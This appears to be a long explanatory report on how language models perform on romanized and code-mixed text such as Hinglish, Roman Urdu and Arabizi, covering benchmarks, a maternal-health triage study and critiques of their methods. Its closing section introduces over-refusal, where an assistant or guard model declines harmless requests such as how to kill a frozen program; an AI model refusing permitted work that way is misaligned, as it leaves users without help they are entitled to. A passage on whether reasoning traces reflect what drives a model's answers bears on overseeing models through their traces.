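The researchers took 100 questions from each of seven tasks and mixed the English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil at three levels, producing 8,400 items. At the level they call 25%, they replaced only task-specific terms and kept the English sentence structure. At 50% they also replaced linking words such as "but" and concrete nouns such as "police". At 75% they also replaced whole clauses and function words such as "is". Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the replacements, and conversion tools put the Indian words into Latin letters.

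The study tested 19 models. For eight of them, the table gives average accuracy across the seven tasks and four languages when the prompt contained no worked examples. Sarvam-30B's training focused on Indian languages.

| Model | English | 25% | 50% | 75% | Change from English to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 61.2% | −7.5 |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 56.1% | −8.1 |
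| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 56.2% | 54.8% | 54.1% | −7.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.3% | 46.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | −8.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 50.1% | 48.6% | 47.8% | 47.9% | −2.2 |
| Mistral-3B | 37.2% | 24.8% | 22.1% | 19.7% | −17.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.3% | 34.4% | 33.3% | 32.9% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5% | 34.7% | 34.0% | 33.8% | +4.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model in every column, but it lost about a ninth of its English accuracy at the heaviest level. Sarvam-30B lost slightly more, despite its training on Indian languages. Mistral-3B, a small model, lost almost half. Giving the models three worked examples raised scores in both forms but left the gaps nearly unchanged. With the examples, Claude scored 74.6% in English and 67.6% at the heaviest level.

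Most of the loss comes at the lightest level of mixing. Claude drops 5.3 points when only the task terms change, then another 2.2 as the text becomes much less English. Some of the lost accuracy may come from writing Hinglish rather than reading it, because every prompt included an instruction to answer in the language and script of the input. That instruction adds difficulty only for mixed questions, and many models failed to write mixed text, as a later section describes.

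Accuracy on mixed text was highest for math, where LLaMA-3.1-70B reached about 80%, and lowest for word analogies and toxicity. Most models got fewer than half of the toxicity items right. Models scored highest in Hindi and lowest in Gujarati, with Bengali and Tamil in between. Das and colleagues attribute this order to the amount of training data in each language. That is plausible, but Tamil's grammar also differs more from that of the other three languages than theirs do from one another.

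### How far to trust these numbers

The size of the gap is uncertain. The test uses English as its baseline and has no version in Devanagari or in romanized Hindi without English, so its results can't separate the effects of language, script and mixing.

The levels also contain less Indian-language text than their names suggest. On the researchers' index, the 75% level averages 0.36, below their target of 0.60 to 0.85. The product reviews at that level average 0.09, so over 90% of their replaceable words are still English. In one sample review at the middle level, "Foldable type of microphone with mic marrum micro sd card slot", the only Tamil word is "marrum" ("and"). The toxicity task raises the average with a score of 0.98, but there the researchers mixed only the label and explanation, not the toxic text.

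Some of the romanized text is also unlike anything people type. A Tamil sample contains "jharibharghaghghaghudhiya", apparently for a word meaning "checkable" that a Tamil speaker would spell more like "sariparkkakoodiya". Human readers would struggle with this too. Native speakers rated the items for naturalness, but on the math problems and word analogies, the raters for Tamil, Bengali and Hindi agreed no more often than chance. Garbled spelling makes a gap look too large and leftover English makes it look too small, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

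The tables also list identical scores, to the last decimal, for Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B at every level, with and without worked examples. Three different models would not match this closely by chance, so at least two of the rows are probably copying errors. The gains for the Qwen3 models look doubtful too, because Qwen3-14B scored only 29.5% in English, well below the 43.4% of the far smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. The gains are more likely to come from scoring that failed to recognize many of its English answers than from better performance in Hinglish. Claude's 68.7% is also low for a strong model on tasks this simple, which suggests strict scoring or faulty answer keys. The best available estimate is that commercial models lose 7 or 8 points, but correcting the test could easily change that by several points.

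### Programming requests

Coding tasks avoid the scoring problem because a program either passes its tests or fails them. *HinglishEval* (Pawagi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) translates the descriptions in HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python exercises, into Hinglish. One translation reads "Diye gaye positive integer n ke odd digits ka product return karo", which asks for the product of the odd digits of a given number. GPT-4 drafted the translations, and seven Hindi-speaking students checked them and corrected 74.

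GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 72.6% of the exercises in English and 58.5% in Hinglish, a net loss of 23 exercises. Phi-3 Medium, a small Microsoft model, also lost 14 percentage points, and Llama 3 70B lost 6. GPT-4 rose from 72.0% to 79.3%, a net gain of 12 exercises. With a gain of that size, and because GPT-4 may have found the Hinglish wording easier after writing most of it, the result does not show that Hinglish is a better language for programming.

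In one exercise, GPT-3.5-Turbo misread an instruction to split a string wherever there was a comma or a space. Its program split the string only where a comma and a space came together. The code ran without an error message, so a beginner might not notice the mistake. Many models made such mistakes on exercises in Hinglish that they solved correctly in English.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the work dates to 2024 (*HinglishEval*, the team's conference slides) and developers have since replaced all of these models. The exercises also favor Hinglish, because terms such as "integer", "list" and "return" stay in English and the prompt includes the function's English name.

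### Language, mixing or script

Finding the cause of the loss requires changing one thing at a time, and *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency* (Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) comes close to doing this. Its test, IndicKLAR, has 2,619 factual questions, such as which continent the Arab League is in, each written in English and in 18 Indian languages in native script. For 11 of the languages, there is also a mixed version that keeps the Indian language's grammar and script but uses English content words in Latin letters. The paper tests nine open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, none with more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

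The models often answered questions correctly in English but got the same questions wrong in an Indian language. Gemma 3 12B got 87% of the questions right in English, 72% in Hindi and 52% in Odia, a language of eastern India. For Qwen2.5 14B the figures were 84%, 52% and 30%. On questions in mixed language, the larger models came within about 5 percentage points of their English accuracy. Sarvam-1, an Indian model, got 44% right in Hindi, 73% in mixed Hindi and English, and 74% in English.

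The models therefore seem to have learned the facts but could not retrieve them when the question was in native script. English words in the question, especially names, helped them do so. For Llama 3.1 8B, an English name in a native-language question worked better than a native-language name in an English question.

Part of the native-script gap may come from the scoring. An answer counts as right only if it begins with the exact text of the expected answer, or the expected answer begins with the exact text of it. A model that spells a foreign country's name slightly differently in Odia therefore gets no credit, even if any reader would understand it. The prompts also began with three worked examples from the English questions, and these examples may have helped most with questions that looked most like English.

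These findings are consistent with those of Das and colleagues, who found that mixing lowers accuracy. In both tests, models were somewhat less accurate on mixed text than on English, by about 5 points in one test and by 7 or 8 for the commercial models in the other. The findings appear to conflict because the researchers stress different comparisons. A person who writes Hinglish gets slightly worse service than an English speaker, but may get much better service than someone who writes only Hindi in Devanagari.

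Mazumder and colleagues also tried romanizing the questions without adding English. This helped only a little, and the mixed questions scored roughly 10 to 20 points higher than either the native-script or the romanized ones. This suggests that Latin letters alone don't explain the improvement. But the researchers had models romanize the questions, and the models sometimes did it badly. One turned the Assamese spelling of "Soviet" into "Choviyee Soobheet". A question romanized by a real user might therefore get a better answer.

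#### Hallucinations in Hinglish

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact without support. Singh's September 2026 study was mainly about detecting hallucinations from a model's internal activity, but it also gives error rates by language. Singh gave three open models a passage and a question about it, and told them to answer briefly using only the passage. The test has 5,674 questions: 1,190 in English, 2,242 in Hindi and the same 2,242 in Hinglish. The table shows the share of answers that Singh's scoring marked as hallucinated.

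| Model | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.5% | 96.7% | 94.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | over 99% | over 99% |

These rates are too high to take at face value. Singh marked an answer as faithful if its words overlapped enough with those of a reference answer. A correct answer in different words could fail, and so could a correct English answer to a Hindi question, because it would share no words with the Hindi reference. The instructions were in English, which may have encouraged English answers. Nearly half of the Hindi questions also come from a second collection with no English version in the test, so the Hindi set isn't a translation of the English one.

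The comparison between Hindi and Hinglish is sounder because it uses the same questions and scoring. Llama's error rate hardly changed, which fits the view that the language matters more than the mixing. The Mistral and Qwen results are less informative because both models failed nearly every question in Hindi, which left little room to do worse in Hinglish.

Singh's Hinglish is unusual, however, because a program made it by keeping the Hindi function words and aiming to replace 40% of the other words with English ones from a dictionary. The program seems to have left the remaining Hindi in Devanagari, so the test is weak evidence about people who type Hinglish entirely in Latin letters. The choice of which words to put in English also differs from IndicKLAR's. A program that swaps common nouns and verbs at random may leave the crucial name in Devanagari, which could be why mixing helped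 in one study and made no difference in the other.

#### Roman Urdu

The effect of script is easiest to see when the words stay the same. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms*, Khan and Akter (2025) collected 2,000 Urdu sentences containing idioms, each written in both the Perso-Arabic script and Latin letters. GPT-5 drafted the romanized versions, and three native speakers edited them until the spelling looked like everyday typing. One sentence compares a salary to "oont ke munh mein zeera" ("a cumin seed in a camel's mouth"), similar to the English idiom "a drop in the ocean".

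They asked seven language models to translate the sentences into English. Gemini 3 did best, scoring 0.77 from native script and 0.70 from Roman Urdu on XCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1. When the researchers told the models to preserve the cultural meaning, the average score was 0.72 from native script and 0.57 from Roman Urdu, a drop about twice as large as Gemini 3's.

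XCOMET may exaggerate the gap. It is a language model that normally reads the original sentence along with the translation, so it could mark down a good translation because it can't read the Roman Urdu. But the pattern was similar on a measure based only on the translation, where Meta's older translation system NLLB fell from 21.1 to 9.7. Idioms are also hard. A model can often guess a misspelled word from the words around it, but "camel" and "cumin" don't help anyone guess that the sentence is about money.

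### Arabizi

The strongest evidence on Arabizi comes from Egypt. In *Nile-Chat* (July 2025), Shang, Abdine and colleagues introduced a family of models for Egyptian Arabic in both Arabic and Latin script. To test them, they translated several English multiple-choice tests into Egyptian Arabic and also converted some of these into Arabizi, so the two versions have largely the same words in different scripts. The table compares Google's Gemma 3 12B with the largest Nile-Chat model, which they made by training Gemma further on Egyptian text, about a quarter of it in Arabizi.

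| Task | Guessing | Gemma 3 12B: Arabic script | Gemma 3 12B: Arabizi | Nile-Chat 12B: Arabic script | Nile-Chat 12B: Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing how a passage continues | 25% | 49.5% | 37.5% | 64.0% | 53.7% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 50% | 65.0% | 53.1% | 70.7% | 65.1% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50% | 63.5% | 51.2% | 63.5% | 60.0% |
| High-school reading questions | 25% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 48.0% | 41.7% |
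| Middle-school reading questions | 25% | 48.9% | 35.3% | 53.1% | 48.9% |

Gemma scored between 10 and 14 points lower in Arabizi than in Arabic script on every task. These drops are more serious than they look, because guessing alone gets a quarter or half of the questions right. Averaged over the five tasks, guessing would score 35%, while Gemma scored 53.6% in Arabic script and 41.6% in Arabizi. It therefore lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing, and almost all of it on the pronoun questions.

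The other general models did no better. Llama 3.1 8B fell by only 8 points on average, but it started from lower scores, and in Arabizi its accuracy was about at chance on the pronoun and high-school reading questions. Models built for Arabic did just as badly. ALLaM 7B, which had some of the best scores in Arabic script, fell from 57.3% to 32.2% on the passage-continuation task.

Nile-Chat lost only 6 points on average, which shows that models can learn Arabizi. But the comparison favors it, because Claude both translated the tests and romanized much of Nile-Chat's training text. The model may have been tested on the same spelling habits it learned in training. Claude's Arabizi is also probably more regular than what Egyptians type, so the general models might do even worse on real messages.

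The evidence is thinner for other dialects. Mahdi (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?*, collected 100 social-media comments in Tunisian Arabizi and tested seven models on them, using the versions available on November 9, 2025. The models had to convert each comment to Arabic script, translate it into English and classify its sentiment as positive, negative or neutral.

| Model | Conversion: character error rate (lower is better) | Translation: METEOR score (higher is better) | Positive, negative or neutral: accuracy |
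|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 | 0.45 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 50% |
| Grok 3 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 51% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.26 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 1.29 | 0.10 | 41% |
| Qwen 3 | 3.16 | 0.09 | 44% |

The character error rate is the number of letters one would have to change, add or delete to produce the correct text, divided by the length of that text. METEOR measures how closely a translation's words match a reference translation, allowing for synonyms. Gemini converted and translated the comments best but came fifth at judging their tone, which suggests that judging tone takes more than reading the words correctly.

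Qwen's error rate of 3.16 means its outputs averaged at least three times the correct length. The model may have added explanations or repeated itself, so the figure measures how well it followed instructions more than how well it read Tunisian.

With only 100 comments, differences of a few points mean little. Calling every comment positive would have been right 37% of the time, so even the best model's 60% is modest. But Mahdi alone supplied the reference answers, and some are open to dispute. For example, Mahdi translates one comment as "I swear, this is mind blowing" but labels it "negative". Tone is also hard to judge in any short comment without context, and the study didn't test the models on the same comments in Arabic script or in English, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from Arabizi.

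Keleg and colleagues found that Arabizi spelling differs by country, so results from one country may not apply to another. *Arabizi vs LLMs* (2025) covers Lebanese, Egyptian and Algerian Arabizi. The project began when a client asked a Brussels language company whether it could translate short Arabizi texts well enough to give their gist. The paper compares five models' translations of real messages, which may not show how well the models would answer those messages.

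*PingPong* (2026) tests how well models summarize conversations and answer questions about them, including Algerian dialogues that mix Arabizi and French. Several models sometimes summarized these dialogues in Arabic script, and scores based on matching words then fell to almost zero even when the summary was correct. Low scores in Arabizi therefore do not always mean that a model misunderstood the text.

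*Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic models, describes an earlier collection of 458,000 instructions in Moroccan Arabic that includes conversion between Arabic script and Arabizi. But there appears to be no public test that compares accuracy on Moroccan questions in the two scripts, as the Egyptian test does.

### Which tasks and languages lose most

The studies use different scales and models, so their gaps can't be ranked exactly, but most show the same pattern. Models do fairly well when the most important words are still in English or are numbers, and badly when they have to understand ordinary words of the other language in an unfamiliar spelling. Math problems keep their numbers, programming exercises keep their technical terms, and the mixed questions in IndicKLAR keep English names. In the Egyptian tests, nearly every word is Arabizi, and general models score close to chance.

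The loan question falls between these cases. "Loan" gives the topic, but the request is in "kya karna padega", which means "what will I have to do". A model that can interpret only the English word might describe the bank's loans instead of explaining how to apply.

The pattern may also explain why languages seem to differ more in some tests than others. Sarvam-1's accuracy on factual questions ranged from 44% in Hindi to 64% in Marathi in native script, but was between 72% and 74% in all nine languages when the content words were in English. Das and colleagues still found Gujarati harder than Hindi in mixed text, perhaps because their heavier levels of mixing replaced the content words as well. General models probably perform worst on Arabizi among the languages in these studies, but no study has compared it with romanized Hindi using the same questions and models.

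None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Das and colleagues tested the newest commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newest model tested on Roman Urdu was Gemini 3, and the newest tested on Tunisian Arabizi was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Egyptian tests and IndicKLAR cover only open models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind the main assistants. The studies include OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o Mini and a small open model, but none of the company's leading models since GPT-4.

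Newer models are likely to make fewer errors overall, but it is less clear whether the gap will shrink. Gemini 3 lost less on Roman Urdu than the average model, and GPT-4 lost nothing on Hinglish programming, where GPT-3.5-Turbo had lost 14 points. But Claude Opus 4.6 lost more on Indi-RomCoM than LLaMA-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Running the Egyptian tests on a current assistant would be an easy way to learn more, since Shang and colleagues have published the questions in both scripts.

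## Understanding a message but acting on it wrongly: a study of maternal health triage

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, so a mistake can leave someone who is bleeding heavily waiting for a reply. Khullar and colleagues posted a study in December 2025, which they have since revised, of how well language models triage romanized messages. The messages came from the maternal health nonprofit described earlier, whose programs have reached over 41 million patients and caregivers in nine Indian states since 2014.

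### The messages, the labels and the models

The sample contains 321 messages in English and 2,832 in the six other languages, of which 1,058 are in native script and 1,774 in romanized text. Annotators gave each message one of three labels:

- *Emergency*: the message describes, or could plausibly describe, a symptom that needs urgent care.
- *Non-emergency*: the matter clearly isn't urgent, such as a question about diet.
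- *Insufficient information*: the message is too vague to judge, such as "I am a BP (Blood Pressure) patient".

Annotators who were unsure whether to use the first label or the last had to choose emergency. Only 2.4% of messages received the last label. As a check, annotators independently labeled 200 messages and agreed on 87.1% of the romanized ones and 87.9% of those in native script. People who know these languages therefore seem to find messages in either script about equally easy to sort.

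The researchers then gave the messages to eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Next-80B (Qwen3-80B below). The instructions listed emergency symptoms, warned that messages might be romanized, and told the model not to penalize informal writing. Each model had to return a label followed by a short explanation.

The real messages in the two scripts have different authors and contents, so the researchers also built a paired test from 453 prompts in HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI. According to *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), physicians had classed 139 of these as emergencies, 134 as non-emergencies and 180 as conditional, meaning that the urgency depends on further details. GPT-4o translated every prompt into the six languages in both scripts, for a total of 5,436 versions.

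### How much the models lost

The study's main measure is weighted F1. For each label, precision is the share of messages with that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of messages deserving the label that get it. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The weighted version averages the F1 scores of the three labels, counting each label in proportion to the number of messages that deserve it.

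The five best models scored in the high 70s to low 80s out of 100, and their scores fell by 1 to 8 points on average when the text was romanized. GPT-4o fell from 78.5 in native script to 75.9, and Qwen3-80B from 78.2 to 70.5. Sarvam-M, a model adapted for Indian languages, lost nearly 7 points. The drop was much larger in some languages. Qwen3-80B lost 4 points in Hindi but 22 in Kannada, and the largest loss, in Nepali, was 24.

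On the HealthBench prompts, the average loss across five models was 5.4 points. This is better evidence that script matters, because both versions of each prompt come from the same English original. But GPT-4o wrote both versions, so any detail it garbled while romanizing would look like an effect of script. Its tidy spelling, however, may make the gap look too small.

Weighted F1 understates the increase in mislabeled messages from native script to romanized text. GPT-4o mislabeled 272 of the 1,058 native-script messages (25.7%) and 575 of the 1,774 romanized ones (32.4%). Its error rate rose by 6.7 points, but its weighted F1 fell by only 2.6 points because many of the extra errors were messages wrongly labeled "insufficient information". Giving a non-emergency that label lowers recall for non-emergencies but not precision, and the "insufficient information" class itself has almost no weight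 in the average.

The table shows where the errors went, averaged over Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek V3.

| Correct label | Model's label | English | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Insufficient information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
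| Non-emergency | Emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models labeled 25.2% of romanized non-emergencies "insufficient information", about twice the native-script rate of 12.8%. They also raised nearly twice as many false alarms on romanized messages as on native-script ones. If romanized messages lacked enough information as rarely as messages in the whole sample did, only about one in twenty of the romanized messages given that label were labeled correctly.

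The models gave this label to 20.2% of English non-emergencies, so by this measure they handled romanized messages only slightly worse than English ones, and native-script messages best. However, the English messages came from different people and may have been vaguer.

### The question about the eighth month

One of the mislabeled messages begins "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye" and asks what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. It is a non-emergency because it asks for general advice and mentions no symptoms, but GPT-4o labeled it "insufficient information". The model's explanation correctly described the message as a general inquiry, but also called it too vague to classify because it mentioned no symptoms.

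GPT-4o correctly labeled as non-emergencies both an English request for "8month pregnancy tips" and a Marathi question in Devanagari about care in the eighth month, giving the lack of symptoms as a reason. It apparently understood the words of the romanized question but misread the intent, treating a request for advice as an incomplete report of a medical problem.

One rule in the instructions may have encouraged this. Models had to choose "insufficient information" when a message was so vague that no symptoms could be matched to the list, and a general question has no symptoms to match. Claude seems to have applied the rule this way. In its explanations of romanized messages, the words "can" and "matched" appear together 50 times with wrong labels and never with right ones. The rule applied to every script, so it can't explain the gap by itself, but it gave models an easy label to fall back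 on when their reading of a message was uncertain.

The three messages about the eighth month are not directly comparable, because the English one mentions pregnancy and the romanized one does not. The "8 month" in the romanized message could be the age of a baby, though the right label would still be non-emergency. A better test would use the same question in Devanagari. GPT-4o also wrote its explanation after the label, so the explanation may be a justification of the choice rather than the reason for it.

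Models can also ask for more information too rarely. A study by You and colleagues gave five models partial medical histories and four possible actions, one of which was to ask for more details. That was the right action in 37 cases, but the models chose it in only 0 to 10 of them. When the researchers asked one model, Jev, a separate yes-or-no question about whether it had enough information, it answered that it needed more details in 36 of those 37 cases, but also in 54 of the 98 others. The size of the gap that Khullar and colleagues found may therefore depend on their instructions, even though these were the same for both scripts.

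### Missed emergencies

The models were less likely to label an emergency a non-emergency when the message was romanized (15.3%, compared with 21.2% in native script). This is the most dangerous error, because it suggests that the patient can wait. However, the models more often labeled romanized emergencies "insufficient information". The harm from that label depends on the service. If the service immediately asks a question, the patient loses a few minutes. If nobody follows up, she may be no better off than if the service had told her not to worry. Counting both errors, the models missed 33.2% of emergencies in native script and 34.6% in romanized text.

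GPT-4o had higher emergency recall in romanized text (64.3%) than in native script (60.6%), but the results for individual languages are less reassuring.

| Language | GPT-4o: native | GPT-4o: romanized | Qwen3-80B: native | Qwen3-80B: romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 75.4% | 70.1% | 78.5% | 64.9% |
| Kannada | 50.0% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 62.7% |
| Marathi | 38.6% | 52.4% | 44.0% | 54.8% |
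| Nepali | 74.5% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 70.7% |
| Punjabi | 80.0% | 67.2% | 81.1% | 67.2% |
| Telugu | 64.9% | 58.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

GPT-4o recognized a smaller share of emergencies in romanized text than in native script in four of the six languages, and Qwen3-80B did so in five. The overall figures don't show this because the mix of languages differs between the two scripts. Both models did worst on Marathi in native script, and Marathi lowers the native-script average more because it makes up 24% of those messages but only 9% of the romanized ones. If each language counts equally, GPT-4o's recall falls from 63.9% in native script to 62.5% in romanized text, and Qwen3-80B's falls from 68.0% to 63.9%.

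The four best models missed about a third of emergencies in every form of writing, including English. This is a larger problem than the gap between scripts, because closing that gap would still leave most of the missed emergencies undetected. Some of them may not have been very serious, since the instructions count any localized pain, even a headache, as an emergency.

### Failing to understand or failing to decide

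A model can mislabel a message because it misunderstood the message, or because it understood it but made a bad decision. To separate the two, Khullar and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, write a reasoning trace, which is text in which a model works through a problem before answering. GPT-5.1 then compared each trace with the original message and judged whether it captured the main symptoms and concerns, regardless of the label. The researchers counted a failed trace as a comprehension failure, and a wrong label with a passing trace as a triage failure.

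The judge's instructions give an example of a comprehension failure. A woman writes in romanized Punjabi that she is seven months pregnant and can't feel the baby move, but the trace describes a seven-month-old baby who isn't moving.

The next table shows how many of the wrong labels on romanized text came with a comprehension failure. The last column gives the change in weighted F1 from native script to romanized text on HealthBench prompts that the model apparently understood in both forms.

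| Language | Comprehension failures: HealthBench | Comprehension failures: WhatsApp | Change when both were understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 8.2% of 122 errors | 27.4% of 234 errors | −2.0 |
| Punjabi | 18.0% of 128 | 53.4% of 73 | +0.8 |
| Marathi | 33.5% of 167 | 61.3% of 62 | −8.9 |
| Nepali | 38.5% of 156 | 65.6% of 32 | −4.7 |
| Kannada | 69.5% of 177 | 80.6% of 103 | −11.2 |
| Telugu | 69.1% of 191 | 73.9% of 153 | −1.0 |

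On HealthBench, most of the Hindi errors were bad decisions, while most of the Telugu and Kannada errors were comprehension failures. Qwen3-32B misread and mislabeled about 132 of the 453 Telugu prompts (29%) but about 10 of the Hindi ones (2%). The researchers attribute this gap to the amount of training data in each language. On the real WhatsApp messages, comprehension failures caused most of the errors in every language except Hindi, perhaps because real spelling is harder to read than GPT-4o's spelling.

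Bad decisions in romanized Hindi may have causes other than romanization. Qwen3-32B mislabeled 27% of the romanized Hindi prompts on HealthBench, but it would probably have made most of these errors in any script, because its weighted F1 in English was only about 75 on a similar set of prompts.

To address this problem, Khullar and colleagues left out the prompts that HealthBench marks as hard and kept 1,527 pairs in which the judge had approved both traces. On these pairs, shown in the last column of the table, weighted F1 was 74.7 in English, 74.8 in native script and 70.9 in romanized text. The researchers conclude that romanization lowers F1 by about 3.8 points even when the model understands the message.

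One example is a patient who had colon surgery three days ago and now has stomach pain and a fever. Physicians had labeled the case an emergency. When the message was in romanized Hindi, the model noted all three facts, called the symptoms "red flags" and mentioned a possible infection, but it chose the conditional label because the message did not specify how severe the symptoms were.

Marathi and Kannada account for about two thirds of the 3.8-point gap, and Telugu and Punjabi had almost none. The figures for single languages are imprecise. If a fifth of the pairs got a different result in the two scripts, the margin of error would be about 2 points for the whole set but about 7 for Kannada, which has only 145 pairs. The true margin for the whole set would be somewhat wider because the same prompts recur in several languages.

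### Whether a reasoning trace shows understanding

The conclusion that models understand romanized messages but act on them wrongly depends on the judge's verdicts on the traces. The judge's instructions allowed it to pass a trace with "slight distortions of secondary information". In triage, the label can depend on a small detail, such as how long a fever has lasted. If traces of romanized messages lose more of these details and still pass, some of the 3.8 points are due to poor comprehension.

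The judge also makes mistakes. People checked its verdicts on 20 romanized messages per language and agreed with about 86% of them, ranging from 75% in Nepali to 95% in Hindi. Suppose one in ten of the romanized messages that passed had in fact been misread, halving the model's chance of labeling them correctly, while the native-script messages had no such problem. That alone would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points.

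GPT-5.1 must be able to read romanized Kannada to judge whether another model has understood it. If both models misread a message in the same way, GPT-5.1 will pass a bad trace. A stronger judge may not solve this. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025), the 25-language study mentioned earlier, found that larger models were not reliably more consistent judges.

Even a perfect judge could use only what is in the trace, which may differ from what determined the label. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on math problems by rerunning a model 50 times from each step of its trace and counting how often it reached the same answer. In one trace, the model checked for a mistake in two similar steps, but only one made a difference, raising the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read the traces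 could only partly identify which steps mattered. In another study of math problems, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning.

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tested comprehension more directly by inserting a correct English translation of each math problem at the start of the model's reasoning trace, so that the model no longer had to work out the meaning. On easy problems, this raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 70% to 88% in Telugu and from 29% to 88% in Swahili. Accuracy in English hardly changed, so most of the gap between languages came from poor comprehension.

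The same researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini to detect misunderstandings by reading the original traces. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on understood and misunderstood problems, was between 51% and 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 is a stronger model and had the easier job of only comparing a trace with a message. But the people who checked its verdicts read the same traces, so their agreement doesn't show that the traces reflect what the model relied on. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends testing this before using traces as evidence, for example by changing a trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

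Some independent evidence supports the researchers' view. GPT-4o labeled romanized messages more accurately when it first rewrote them in native script, so it could evidently read many of the messages it had mislabeled. Repeating Kang and colleagues' experiment with triage messages would be more informative. If the 3.8-point gap disappeared when the trace began with a correct translation, the cause would be poor comprehension.

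### Labels that change between runs

Khullar and colleagues also measured how stable the labels were by running Qwen3-32B on each message at five temperatures, from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely word. The flip rate here is the share of messages that got more than one label across the five runs. This differs from the flip rate described earlier, which compares the outcomes of two versions of a request.

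Here is an invented example with four messages, where E means emergency and N means non-emergency.

| Message | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | Flipped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bleeding | E | E | E | E | E | No |
| Mild constipation | N | N | N | E | N | Yes |
| Diet question | N | N | N | N | N | No |
| Fever after birth | E | N | E | N | N | Yes |

Two of the four messages flipped, so the flip rate is 2/4 = 50%. The constipation message counts as much as the fever message, although only one of its five labels differed. The flip rate does not measure accuracy, since a model that labeled every message a non-emergency would score 0.

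For the WhatsApp messages, the researchers left out the "insufficient information" label and counted only changes between the other two. Labels flipped more often for romanized text than for native script in both datasets, so two women who send the same romanized message could get different advice by chance. The researchers also conclude that small changes in spelling can change the label. That may be true, but their test varied the temperature, not the spelling. To test spelling, they could spell each message several ways and keep the temperature at 0.

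### The estimate of nearly two million errors

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors at this one nonprofit. They start with the 41 million people its programs have reached, take the 56% of sampled messages that were romanized, and apply an average performance loss of 8.6%:

41,000,000 × 0.56 × 0.086 ≈ 1,970,000.

The calculation assumes that each of the 41 million people sends one message and that a model triages it. But 41 million is the number of people the nonprofit's programs have reached since 2014, not the number who have written to a chatbot. The same formula gives about 6,400 errors for the roughly 133,000 conversations behind the sample, counting one message per conversation. However, the total could exceed 2 million if tens of millions of people used such a service regularly.

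The other two figures are also uncertain. The 56% partly reflects how the researchers drew their sample. The 8.6% is an average loss in performance across models and languages, not a count of extra errors, though it is close to the increase in wrong labels for the two models with available counts (6.7 points for GPT-4o and 8.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5). Replacing it with the 5.4-point loss on HealthBench, where the messages have the same content in both scripts, would give about 1.2 million errors.

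Few of these would be emergencies that a model dismissed as harmless, because the best models made that error less often in romanized text. Most of the extra errors on non-emergencies were requests for more information, like the one implied by GPT-4o's label for the woman who asked about the eighth month.

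## Refusals of harmless requests and missed signs of harm

In the triage study, a model could label a message "insufficient information". A general assistant has no such labels, but it makes a similar decision whenever it answers or declines a request. It can decline a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program (over-refusal), or treat a dangerous message as an ordinary one (missed harm). The writer of a dangerous message may want help hurting someone else or may be the one in danger.

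### Where each error happens

In a service with a guard model, the guard checks each message first. If it blocks the message, the user gets a standard notice and the assistant never receives the request. Otherwise, the assistant can still refuse. A harmless request therefore fails if either component makes a mistake, but a harmful request gets through only if both do.

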